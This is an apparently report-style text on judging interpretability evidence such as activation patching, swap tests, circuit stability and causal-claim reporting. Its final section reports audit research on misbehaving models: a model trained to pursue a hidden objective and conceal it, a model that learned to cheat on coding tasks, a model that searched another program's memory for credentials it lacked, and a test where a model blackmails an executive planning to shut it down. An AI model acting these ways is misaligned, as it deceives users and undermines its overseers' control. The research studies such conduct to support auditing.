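The direction of the swap can matter as much as the measure. In noising, researchers copy a corrupted activation into a clean run. In denoising, they copy a clean activation into a corrupted run. Suppose the output is x times y, and both are 3 on the clean input and 1 on the corrupted input, so the output is 9 on the clean input and 1 on the corrupted one. Noising x gives 1 × 3 = 3, a fall of 6. Denoising x gives 3 × 1 = 3, a rise of 2. Both results are correct, and they differ because the effect of x depends on y.

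Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the difference the interaction effect. Write $Y(i, j)$ for the output when the component has its value from input j and everything that bypasses it comes from input i, with c for clean and k for corrupted. Then

$$\mathrm{INT} = Y(c,c) - Y(k,c) - Y(c,k) + Y(k,k)$$

In the example, the interaction is 9 − 3 − 3 + 1 = 4, or 6 − 2. If the output were x plus y, both experiments would give 2 and the interaction would be zero.

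In GPT-2 small, interactions are large enough to change which heads seem to matter. Denoising one name mover, head 9 in layer 9, raises the logit difference by 2.58, more than denoising any other head does. Noising the same head lowers it by only 0.29, which ranks 12th. Nine heads that detect repeated names or pass on their positions rank among the top 26 under noising, but only one of them does under denoising. The corrupted prompt used for denoising has no repeated name, so these heads have no repetition to process when the experimenter restores them.

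The two directions disagree more when the inputs differ more. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two rankings of heads by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For subject–verb agreement, where the inputs differ in a single word, the correlation was 0.996. For indirect object identification, it was 0.919 when they exchanged the two names and 0.509 when they used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with three unrelated names was only 0.15.

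Similar inputs make results more consistent, but they can hide part of the mechanism. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues only exchanged the names, noising ranked all four induction heads in Wang's circuit outside the top 26. When they used three unrelated names, one of those heads ranked second. A provider should report results for both noising and denoising, use at least two kinds of corruption, and explain any component that appears in only one direction or under only one kind of corruption.

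Interactions also make it unsafe to add up single-site effects. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the activations of all 26 heads in the circuit with corrupted ones, the logit difference fell by 4.75, but it fell by only 3.68 when they replaced all 144 heads in the model. The other 118 heads favor the right name when the circuit works and the wrong name when it doesn't. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), disabling eleven name movers and backup heads together had an effect of 1.30, almost twice the sum of their separate effects (0.67). If a claim concerns a group of components, the provider has to swap the whole group together.

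Causal-abstraction tests handle interactions better than effect sizes do, because the algorithm predicts an output for each mixture of base and source values. If it multiplies two variables, its predictions already include the interaction. But validation on artificial models may give false confidence. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component in 99 of 129 transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs, so performing well on those 99 models is little evidence that a procedure can handle interactions.

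### Variation between datasets and between runs

Even when the corruption, measure and direction are fixed, effects differ between inputs. Méloux and colleagues measured exact effects for every connection in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. With a fast gradient approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, though this method also has the errors that Zhang and Wang documented.

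An average can still be reliable when results vary across inputs. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 1,000 independent inputs has a standard error of only 1.6% of the mean. Errors matter more when a procedure ranks thousands of connections and keeps the highest, because small errors change which ones are kept.

Méloux and colleagues measured the resulting instability by bootstrap resampling. They drew 100 new datasets from the original, sampling with replacement, and ran the whole search on each. They compared the circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. The index averaged 0.561 across models and tasks, which for two circuits of 100 connections each means about 72 in common. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average of 0.8, or about 89 in common, as a minimum for calling a circuit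 stable.

The instability is real, but some of these circuits were poor to begin with. In one Llama model with about a billion parameters, the circuits for indirect object identification had only 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of inputs. An assessor would reject them before considering stability, and an index based on so few connections fluctuates easily. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, also found that circuits found with a better approximation were at least as stable under resampling, and often more stable. Part of the variation therefore comes from the search method rather than the model.

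Fitted swaps also vary with the random starting point of distributed alignment search, and an interval computed from 5,000 swaps describes only one fit. If five fits score 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92 and 0.71, reporting only a narrow interval around 0.95 hides the most important result, the 0.71. The provider should therefore report an interval for each fit and also repeat the fitting on resampled training pairs.

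### Rare inputs and stratified reporting

An average weights each kind of input by how common it is, but safety often depends on uncommon inputs. Suppose a company claims that a model refuses dangerous requests by a certain mechanism. Ordinary requests make up 99% of the population, and the swaps agree with the claim on 97% of them. The other 1% are requests that tell the model to ignore its rules, and the swaps agree with the claim on 40% of those. The overall IIA is 0.99 × 0.97 + 0.01 × 0.40, or 0.964. Raising agreement on the uncommon requests from 40% to 100% would increase the overall IIA by only 0.006.

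A larger sample makes the average more precise, but it can still contain too few rare inputs to give a precise result for them. Among 738 randomly drawn swaps, about seven would involve a request to ignore the rules, and Hoeffding's margin for seven swaps is ±0.51. If such requests made up 0.1% of the population, the sample would have a 48% chance of containing none.

In stratified reporting, the experimenter divides the inputs into groups in advance, samples each group separately, and gives a score and an interval for each. With five groups, a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence for all five together, this takes about 1,060 swaps per group, or 5,300 in total. The experimenter can still calculate the overall score by weighting each group's score by the group's share of the population. If even a few failures in a group would be serious, the assessor can set a stricter rule. For example, 299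 independent swaps with no failures show with 95% confidence that the failure rate in that group is below 1%.

Choosing the groups is difficult because a model may use several mechanisms for what people see as one task. Wu, Tonin and Cevher identified a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two clusters according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap. One patch favoured plural verbs in one prompt and singular verbs in another. The researchers conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because the number of templates is unlimited.

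This seems too pessimistic for an audit, which can state which templates its claim covers, but it is a good reason to split the results by template as well as by topic. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, similarly recommend using several prompt distributions, testing on random or complete slices of the data, and reporting the cases that went wrong.

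Extreme results in a small group should be interpreted carefully, because some measures exaggerate them. Faithfulness, for example, divides the circuit's effect by the full model's effect. If the full model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.11, the ratio is 11, even though the effects differ by only 0.10. Effects of 0.8 and 0.4 give a ratio of 0.5, which looks much better, although the difference is four times as large. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that most of the extremely bad scores for single prompts came from a near-zero denominator. A report on rare inputs should give the difference alongside the ratio, so that assessors can distinguish a failed explanation from a prompt on which the full model's effect is close to zero.

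## How published studies overclaim, and the reporting rules proposed

A provider can compute a swap score correctly and still draw a conclusion the score does not support. Researchers have tried to count how often this happens in published work and have proposed rules for what a paper must state. An assessor could apply the same rules to a provider's report.

### A survey of unstated assumptions

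In *Position*, a May 2026 preprint, Lin and Liu looked for identification assumptions in interpretability papers, which are conditions that must hold for a measured effect to support the causal claim drawn from it. In the addition network, an output of 14 supports the claim that L carries S only if the swap did not work through a dormant pathway, and the output gives no information about whether it did.

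Lin and Liu chose ten papers from four areas of interpretability research. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of these assumptions. Five used a validation score, such as the size of a patching effect, in place of the missing assumptions. Three partly did so, including the Alpaca study and the paper that introduced distributed alignment search (DAS). The other two, including the study by Makelov and colleagues, kept scores and assumptions separate. Both set out to criticise existing methods.

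Lin and Liu selected the ten papers on purpose, and one person coded them, so eight out of ten is not an estimate for the field. They then had two people code another 30 papers, and report that none of these had a dedicated section either. They treat this as their most robust finding, but it has almost no evidential value, because the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year, and so could not have found a section in the main text.

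In the second sample, 19 or 26 of the 30 abstracts used a validation score as a substitute in this way, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.43 on this question and 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. When another coder repeated the work, agreement with the settled labels fell to 0.25 and 0.08. The survey is fair evidence that some prominent papers leave their assumptions unstated, but an assessor should not quote its percentages.

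### The assumptions, and a rule for disclosing them

The lists of assumptions are more useful than the counts. Lin and Liu name three assumptions for activation patching and two for causal abstraction. The table's last column lists tests from other studies that challenge each assumption.

| Assumption | What has to be true | A test that could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| circuit completeness (patching) | the chosen components include every route that produces the behaviour | causal scrubbing |
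| pathway exclusivity (patching) | the patch does not activate dormant parallel routes | clamping the later layers |
| metric sufficiency (patching) | the measure reflects the property in the claim | a second measure on the same swaps |
| alignment faithfulness (causal abstraction) | network and algorithm still correspond when someone intervenes | swaps on a new kind of input |
| optimization validity (causal abstraction) | the search found a real alignment, not an artefact | the same search on an untrained network |

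The assumptions a provider needs depend on the claim. Circuit completeness is needed to claim "this is how the model does it", but not to claim only that a site carries a variable. Pathway exclusivity matters just as much for DAS as for patching, although Lin and Liu list it only under patching. They also leave out the assumption that the input pairs separate the proposed variable from its rivals. The swaps from (4, 5, 6) looked like evidence for S because that assumption didn't hold. Lin and Liu do say that their lists are only examples.

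Their proposed rule has five parts.

1. The abstract says whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, the abstract names the strategy that supports it, such as activation patching.
3. A numbered section in the main text lists the assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, the authors provide a test that could refute it, an analysis of how the conclusions would change if it were false, or a statement of what finding would count against it.
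5. The authors discuss how their conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

Lin and Liu borrowed the rule from econometrics, where researchers who make a causal claim have to say what makes the inference valid. They illustrate it with Kevin Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification. Under the rule, the paper would have had to state that the circuit includes every route, that patching does not activate a parallel circuit, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. Reviewers could then have asked about parallel routes a year before Makelov and colleagues raised the problem.

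### Two mechanisms for one network

Two peer-reviewed studies of the same small network reached different conclusions about how it works. Lan and colleagues cite this disagreement to argue that the field needs auditing standards.

The network receives two permutations (reorderings) of five items and must output the single permutation that results from doing one after the other. Five items have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible inputs, and anyone can check all of them.

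Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, presented an algorithm based on representation theory, the branch of mathematics that turns permutations into matrices. Write ρ(a) for the matrix of permutation a. Multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for the combined permutation ab. The network then compares every candidate answer c by computing

$$\mathrm{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right)$$

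where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This is largest when c is the right answer, because c⁻¹ then undoes ab. The researchers concluded that networks consistently learn this algorithm, and reported that ablations (removing parts of the network) confirmed it.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up and found no sign that the network multiplies matrices, apart from a trivial case with one-by-one matrices. In their account, neurons respond to cosets, which are sets of permutations that share a feature, such as taking 1 to 5. A neuron for that coset adds one number for the first permutation to another for the second. The sum is zero if and only if the combined permutation takes 1 to 5, so any other sum rules that out. With one type of neuron for each of the 25 combinations of item and place, the network can identify the answer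 by elimination.

Stander and colleagues tested this by intervening on 128 trained networks. They altered parts of the networks rather than copying activations between inputs, but the reasoning is the same as for swaps. If the proposed mechanism is right, each change should have a particular effect. Reversing the sign of one permutation's contribution stops the numbers from cancelling, and accuracy fell from 99.99% to 0%. Reversing both signs preserves the cancellation, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Each neuron normally outputs zero if its sum is negative. When they made it output the sum's absolute value instead, accuracy was 100% and the remaining error shrank. They said they became confident in their account only after these experiments.

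Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then showed that both earlier studies had described real properties of the neurons. Chughtai and colleagues had noticed that each neuron draws on a single matrix representation, and Stander and colleagues had noticed that each is roughly constant on cosets. A neuron's response to one of the permutations has both properties exactly when it comes from a small set of vectors that the matrices permute. In the main example, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Neither earlier study had explained how the neurons work together to produce the answer. Chughtai and colleagues had left the non-linear step unexplained, and Stander and colleagues had not determined the output weights.

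The most important result for an auditor is that when Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which the coset explanation cannot be right, the results went in the same direction. Stander and colleagues had therefore become confident because of a series of successful predictions that did not rule out a different mechanism. Wu and colleagues conclude that in this case interventions can give strong evidence against an explanation but weaker evidence for it.

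They also applied a more demanding test, introduced by Jason Gross and colleagues in 2024, which turns an explanation into a guarantee about accuracy. A program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates how far the right answer leads every other answer. It then calculates the most that the real network's deviations from the ideal one could reduce this lead. If the right answer leads by 5 and the deviations can reduce that by at most 3, the real network must also be right. A good explanation should make this check faster than trying every input.

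The coset explanation yielded a guaranteed accuracy of 0% for all 100 trained networks. The new explanation yielded a guarantee of at least 95% for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it took to check every input. For roughly half the networks, it yielded no guarantee, and inspection showed that many of these did deviate from the explanation. A failed guarantee is weak evidence against an explanation, because the program may have underestimated the accuracy. Nobody has shown that such guarantees are practical for large language models. But the method revealed gaps that the earlier interventions had missed.

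Lan and colleagues attribute the conflict to inconsistent methods that made the two studies impossible to compare. That doesn't fit the papers well, because both teams used the same task and architecture and differed mainly in which regularities they noticed and how far their conclusions went beyond them. A shared experimental protocol would have helped with the earlier evidence that Stander and colleagues could not reproduce, but it would not have stopped either team from presenting a partial description as the whole algorithm. The third study's explanation is also incomplete, because it covers only about half of the networks.

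### Ten audit steps and a medical example

Lan and colleagues suggest ten steps for auditing an activation-patching study.

1. Define the behaviour and the hypotheses.
2. Collect the model version, code, prompts, random seeds and measures.
3. Check that the prompts are relevant and that no test material has leaked.
4. Check that the corrupted prompts look natural and really change the behaviour.
5. Check that the measure fits the hypothesis.
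6. Check that the patched components match the claim in kind and size.
7. Record the clean and corrupted results before patching.
8. Reproduce some of the reported effects.
9. Repeat the analysis with other measures, corruptions, seeds and prompts.
10. Review the causal interpretation, look for redundant or opposing components, and write down the limitations.

Their invented medical example shows why auditors should check more than whether results reproduce. A hospital wants to use a model that reads short patient descriptions and flags possible heart attacks. Researchers claim to have found the components that do the reasoning. The auditors inspect the prompts, confirm that removing the key symptoms changes the label, and reproduce the main plots with new seeds. These checks pass, but the auditors then notice that the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When they recompute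 the effects as logit differences between "urgent" and "non-urgent", several supposedly important components have little effect or shift the output in the wrong direction. The auditors reject the central claim and ask for a new study.

A patch can raise a label's probability while lowering its logit difference when the model can output many different words. Suppose the model gives "urgent" a probability of 20%, "non-urgent" 10%, and all other words 70%. After a patch, these become 30%, 30% and 40%. The probability of "urgent" has risen, but it is now only as likely as "non-urgent", so the logit difference has dropped from 0.69 to 0. If the model could output only those two labels, the two measures would always move in the same direction, and the auditors would have found no disagreement between them.

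The example also shows the danger of a fixed rule. Under step 5, Lan and colleagues recommend the logit difference over raw probability. An auditor who applied this rule mechanically could have accepted the disputed MLP direction in GPT-2, which had a large effect on the logit difference but rarely changed the answer. By following step 9, the auditor would have found the conflict between the measures, but would still have had to decide which one suited the claim.

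Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. They want guidelines to be one consideration among many, and point out that an audit may omit the test a study would fail. For example, they recommend checks on random models elsewhere, but their ten steps don't mention an untrained network. A provider with a flexible alignment map could complete all ten steps without finding anything the model learned.

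### Three types of causal claim

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims into types using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each type needs stronger evidence than the one before.

An associational claim is that two things vary together. "One can read S from the activation at L" is associational, and a probe is enough to support it. An interventional claim is about what happens on average when somebody changes something, as in "replacing the activation at L gives the predicted output on 93% of these pairs". A counterfactual claim is about what would have happened in one particular case if something had been different, as in "on this input, the network would have answered 14 if L had held 11".

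In medicine, counterfactual claims are hard to check because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. They are easier to check in a neural network, because an auditor can rerun the same input with one activation changed and observe the result. But auditors' claims usually go beyond the run they observed. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that complied with a harmful request. If changing an activation makes the model refuse that request, the auditor knows what would have happened in that case, but not what the same change would do to other requests.

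They also say that studies often treat sufficient components as necessary ones. If patching a set of components changes the output, then changing those components is sufficient to change the behaviour under the tested conditions. This doesn't show that they are the only mechanism, or that the model needs them, since another mechanism may be able to produce the same behaviour. Running swaps in both directions, by noising and denoising, is a practical step towards testing necessity. Uniqueness is a separate claim, and testing it requires looking for alternative mechanisms.

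Joshi and colleagues assessed 186 claims from 50 papers and found that 53.5% could be read as stronger than the method supports, with a 95% interval of about 44% to 63%. A typical example is a patching study's claim to have found "the circuit" for a task.

Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, made most of the classifications, with some human checking. When seven models repeated the exercise with fixed instructions, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%, and the same Claude model gave 42%. The classification also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured how a reader could interpret the words, not whether the findings were wrong. The study shows that ambiguous wording is common, but the exact share depends heavily on who interprets the verbs.

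The survey's instructions and the checklist offered to researchers classify the same wording and methods differently. The instructions treat "X encodes Y" as the strongest type of claim, while the checklist treats it as an association. The instructions class DAS swaps as interventional evidence, but the checklist classes interchange interventions, the same kind of test, as counterfactual. The paper's appendix supports the interventional label, because a swap test measures how often predictions hold across many pairs. An assessor should therefore ask the provider what result would have made the claim false, rather than accept or reject a report because of a word like "encodes".

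### One result in three wordings

Suppose a provider studies how a language model judges whether a price lies between two bounds. The proposed algorithm first checks the price against the lower bound. The provider uses distributed alignment search (DAS) to fit a linear map at the last token in layer 15, freezes the map, and then runs 738 independent swaps on new prompts. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 0.91, with a margin of 0.05. The same search scores 0.55 on an untrained copy of the model, and a rival algorithm that uses the midpoint between the bounds scores 0.62 on the trained model. All prices are in dollars. The provider also clamps the later neurons to their natural ranges and finds no sign of a dormant pathway.

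An overclaimed report would read: "The model judges prices by checking them against the lower bound, and this check takes place in layer 15."

An accurate statement of such a result would be longer: "On new prompts with prices in dollars, replacing a fitted subspace at the last token in layer 15 gave the output predicted by the lower-bound algorithm in 91% of swaps, with a margin of 5 percentage points. The same search scored 55% on an untrained model, and the midpoint algorithm scored 62%. This is evidence that the subspace carries the result of the lower-bound check on such prompts. It assumes that the swaps did not work through a dormant pathway. We tested this only by checking for single neurons outside their natural range. We did not test other currencies, or whether the model also holds this result elsewhere."

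A report that is too weak would read: "Activity in layer 15 is associated with price judgements."

The first version presents a result about altered runs as a statement about how the model always works. "The model judges prices by" implies that no other mechanism contributes, which the provider did not test. "Takes place in layer 15" implies that the layer does the check, but an earlier layer may have done it and passed the answer on. The sentence also omits the currency, so a reader would expect it to hold for prices in lira, and it does not report that 9% of the swaps contradicted the algorithm.

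A sceptic could still challenge the accurate version by proposing a better rival explanation, or by arguing that the site holds the price and the bound separately and that later layers compare them. But the sceptic would know which assumption to dispute and could run an experiment to test it.

The weak version sounds cautious but understates the evidence. A probe could have supported it without any swaps, and almost any result would be compatible with it. Weak wording can also serve the provider's interests. Suppose that swapping the subspace for an applicant's sex reliably changes a hiring model's score. If the provider reports only that "some activations correlate with sex", it omits the causal finding, and an assessor could easily conclude that the model detects sex but doesn't use it. Assessors therefore need to check the wording against the results for both understatement and overstatement.

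### Objections to disclosure and early standards

A provider could copy the same five assumptions into every report without checking whether they hold, and Lin and Liu accept that such sections could become performative. They say reviewers should distinguish substantive assumptions and tests from boilerplate. The rule makes this harder than it should be, because its fourth part lets authors describe a finding that would count against an assumption without looking for it. Elsewhere in the paper, Lin and Liu ask authors to test or stress at least one core assumption. This stricter version is better for an audit, and the assessor should choose which assumption the provider tests, since a provider would naturally pick the one least likely to fail.

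Disclosing an assumption is useful even when nobody can test it fully. No existing method can rule out every dormant pathway, so an assessor who relies on a swap result accepts some risk that a dormant pathway produced it. Disclosure lets the assessor decide whether that risk is tolerable for the decision at hand, rather than take it unknowingly.

Some researchers regard interpretability as engineering and may see no need for rules about causal claims. Lin and Liu reply that their rule applies only to papers that use causal language, so anyone can avoid it by describing results more modestly. This works for research papers, but in an audit, a provider who avoids the rule this way should not then cite the result as evidence of a mechanism.

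The objection to early standards is harder to answer, because interpretability methods change quickly and a rule written now could oblige providers to keep using a method after researchers have found it unreliable. Lan and colleagues reply that general techniques such as activation patching are likely to last, that early drafts would expose disagreements, and that waiting would leave a literature too large and varied to organise. They want minimal guidelines that anyone can challenge and revise, and say nobody should adopt or trust an audit system before it has been tested in practice.

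This reply suits researchers better than regulators. Researchers can revise an online guideline within days, but a provider preparing for a conformity assessment needs to know which version applies. Standards for what a report must contain are less likely to go out of date than standards that fix a method or a pass mark. A rule that made the logit difference compulsory, for example, would already be causing mistakes. Lan and colleagues cite a precedent from biology, the MIAME rules, which set out the minimum that researchers must report about experiments measuring the activity of many genes at once. A similar rule for swaps could require the alignment map, the input pairs, the rival algorithms and the failed runs, all of which an assessor would still need if a better method replaced DAS.

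## Internal evidence in audits of real models

Developers already use internal evidence when they assess the safety of large models, but little of it comes from swaps between inputs. More often, researchers read the activations without changing them. They also use steering, which adds or subtracts a direction in the activations to strengthen or weaken a concept, and ablation, which removes the direction. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published several examples in research papers and system cards (the safety reports that accompany its models). None involves an assessor accepting a swap test in a formal conformity assessment. Assessors have had little occasion to do so, because neither the EU's requirements for high-risk systems nor the audit requirement in Illinois applies yet.

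### Four teams and a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could find a problem deliberately put into a model. They trained a language model on the idea that reward models have a fixed set of biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The resulting model tailored its answers to those biases and concealed this objective from users.

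Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the objective. Their techniques included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and did not find it.

This is good evidence for giving auditors more than chat access, but much weaker evidence that activations help, because every team that had the weights also had the data. If the training data describe the biases, a text search may find them without any interpretability. Separating the effects of the weights and the data would require at least one team with only the weights and another with only the data.

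The teams also had to discover an objective. A swap test checks a hypothesis the team already has, so it could have helped a team confirm a suspicion but not form one.

A larger experiment, *AuditBench* (2026), gives some reason to doubt internal tools. It consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Each behaviour was instilled in two ways and at two levels of adversarial training, which is meant to make it harder to uncover. An AI agent then questioned each model using either prompting tools or interpretability tools, and succeeded most often with prompting tools supported by additional software. This result may partly reflect the agent's limits, because an investigator may be unable to interpret the right evidence even when an internal tool reveals it. But a provider can't assume that internal access makes an audit better.

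### Exchanging one concept for another

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran tests closely related to the activation swap on Anthropic's commercial models. They first estimated how a small change in an activation would affect the model's tendency to produce each token, immediately or later in the text, and averaged the effect over 1,000 ordinary prompts. This method, which they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, gives a direction for each token at each layer.

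One of the prompts Gurnee and colleagues used is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The proposed algorithm identifies the animal, then looks up its number of legs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but its direction is active in the middle layers. When they swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

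In symbols, with h for the activation and V for a matrix whose two columns are the directions for the two words,

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which extracts the two amounts, and σ exchanges them. If the activation contains 4 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", it contains 1 and 4 afterwards. Everything outside these two directions stays the same.

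Unlike an ordinary swap, this one has no source input. The experimenter rearranges values from a single run, so the altered activation may contain a different amount of "ant" than a real prompt about ants would produce. But the experimenter still predicts a specific result, as one should in a causal-abstraction test.

| What Gurnee and colleagues exchanged | Swaps that gave the predicted answer |
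|---|---|
| unspoken intermediate concept, Haiku 4.5 | 54% of 50 |
| unspoken intermediate concept, Sonnet 4.5 | 70% of 50 |
| unspoken intermediate concept, Opus 4.5 | 70% of 50 |
| one concept across sixteen kinds of question | 76 of 192 (40%) |
| the same, at double strength | 101 of 192 (53%) |

A 70% success rate is more impressive here than on a yes-or-no task, because the model could have continued with almost any word. But with only 50 prompts, the 95% interval is about 56% to 81%. The 192 trials used countries, months, animals and number words. Countries swapped most reliably and number words poorly. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present along their J-lens direction before the swap. Either the model computes with small numbers in some other way, or the J-lens has the wrong directions for them.

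Unlike directions from distributed alignment search (DAS), the J-lens directions were not fitted to the predicted outputs of these swaps, so training cannot have produced the agreement between prediction and result. But they come from effects on output words, so the "spider" direction might contain some of the answer "8". Gurnee and colleagues checked this by swapping the answers directly. The intermediate concept had its effect about 17 percent earlier in the layers than the answer did, which is good evidence that the answer does not account for the concept's effect.

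They also checked whether other directions would work as well. For each intermediate concept, they averaged the activations from prompts that imply it and split the result into a part made of J-lens directions and a remainder. Swapping the first part gave the predicted answer in 61% of 90 prompts, although that part typically explained only 10–15% of the variance. Swapping the remainder worked in 28%, but in only 6% when they held the relevant J-lens amounts at their normal values, so most of the remainder's effect passed through the J-lens directions.

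### Swaps between two prompts

In one case, Gurnee and colleagues did swap strategy directions between two prompts. Both prompts show a history of choices between A and B that ends in A. The first includes an instruction to repeat the last choice because its outcome made the model happy. The second includes an instruction to switch because the outcome made the model sad. The model answers A to the first prompt and B to the second. After the swap, both answers flipped.

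This pair of prompts cannot show whether the directions carry the strategy or the finished choice, because either would produce the same flips. A source prompt whose history ends in B with a sad outcome would distinguish the two. The model switches to A on that prompt. Swapping the directions from it into the happy prompt should change the answer from A to B if they carry the strategy, "switch", and leave it at A if they carry the finished choice.

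In the arithmetic prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the intermediate results are similar to the addition network's variable S, but the test uses a production model, Opus 4.5. The J-lens shows 21, then 42, then 49, in the order the calculation needs them. The paper reports that activation patching found causal effects at the same depths. This supports the claim that the model calculates in stages, but people can easily break this kind of sum into steps. A concept such as deception has no equally clear sequence of intermediate values.

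Another experiment shows how narrowly an auditor should interpret such results. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model Spanish passages and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. The model then said the passage was in French, and when they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked. Across eight passages, the swap reliably changed answers to questions about the language but hardly affected the continuations.

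A variable can control a model's answers to questions about its input without controlling how the model uses that input in other tasks. If a provider tests a hiring model's representation of an applicant's sex by swapping activations while the model answers questions about the applicant, the swaps may give no information about how the model scores CVs, so the provider has to run them on the scoring task itself.

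### Reading an objective that the researchers already knew

The J-lens can also list, without any intervention, the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce. Gurnee and colleagues tried this on the model that Marks and colleagues had trained. At the start of its answers, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words, even on prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective.

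The researchers knew the objective when they counted the words "reward" and "bias", so the audit was not blind. An auditor who did not know the objective would have seen those words listed among ordinary ones such as "chat" and "assistant", and might well have ignored them. The comparison model helps a lot, but an auditor of a real product seldom has a copy of the model without the suspected problem.

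A similar test on a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks is harder to interpret. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared in the readout on ordinary coding prompts after the model had trained on documents describing the cheats, but before it practised them in reinforcement learning. The signal grew during reinforcement learning, but its early appearance suggests that the readout partly reflects what the model has read, so an assessor should not treat it as proof that the model cheats.

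### Steering and ablation in safety assessments

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an episode in which the model lacked the credentials for a task and searched another program's memory for them. Researchers then steered the model along a sparse autoencoder feature they had labelled "unsafe and risky code". The search for credentials decreased both when they weakened the feature, because the model completed the task by ordinary means, and when they strengthened it, because the model refused.

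An auditor who saw only the first result might conclude that the feature drives the misconduct, while one who saw only the second might call it a safeguard. Anthropic concludes that such features make the bad idea more salient at low strength and trigger refusal at high strength. That may be right, but the experiment leaves room for other explanations because steering does not compare the output with a stated algorithm's prediction. A report on steering should at least show the effects in both directions and at several strengths.

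Anthropic also tested whether the model behaves better because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers weakened three directions related to testing and monitoring, and compared the results with those for random directions taken from pairs of harmless sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about it leaving. The system card reports "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly cooperation with misuse. The random directions had smaller or statistically insignificant effects. The system card's wording fits the evidence well, and the controls make the finding more credible.

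The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 produced a similar result. In that model's system card, Anthropic says it "experimented with" interpretability methods as practical tools, which is suitably modest. It suggested that misuse may have increased either because the tests make the model look safer than it will be in use, or because awareness of possible testing is part of how the model recognises misuse. In the second case, that awareness would also help the model recognise misuse outside tests. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the second explanation should not be very hard to test. A first step would be to check whether the same directions are active when real users make harmful requests.

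Gurnee and colleagues used ablation to study the same question in a test where Sonnet 4.5 can blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. They removed the J-lens directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The share of runs in which the model's reasoning mentioned a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. They conclude that the ablation was "sufficient to surface a misaligned propensity that is otherwise entirely concealed".

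"Concealed" is a strong word for this evidence because it implies that the propensity was there all along. Removing some thirty directions could also have damaged the model's judgement. The main text compares the ablated runs only with normal ones, so it does not show what removing the same number of unrelated directions would do. The 180 runs also came from only six prompts, so the increase is less certain than it would be with 180 independent cases. Gurnee and colleagues rightly add that the model still did not blackmail in the large majority of ablated runs, so its good behaviour did not depend only on recognising the test.

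Anthropic's summary for Claude Mythos 5 says that when the model does something reckless, interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". The Mythos Preview card was more cautious about the search for credentials. It said the activations suggested awareness of a risk but gave no clear evidence that the model knew its actions were wrong. Wherever a report uses the word "aware", an assessor should ask whether the evidence shows awareness of risk or awareness of wrongdoing.

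### The case for internal evidence

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only query a model will miss problems that auditors with more access could find. With the weights, activations and gradients, an auditor can construct stronger attacks, interpret the model and train it further to see what it can do. The paper also calls for auditors to see documentation, data and the developer's internal findings. The exercise by Marks and colleagues supports giving auditors this broader access more strongly than it supports giving them activations alone.

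Sengupta and colleagues want private audits and certification to rest on internal evidence. They add that insurers could examine how robust a model's safety-critical circuits are before pricing a policy. All three authors did this work at a company, Lexsi Labs, which is relevant to weighing their case for a market in such services.

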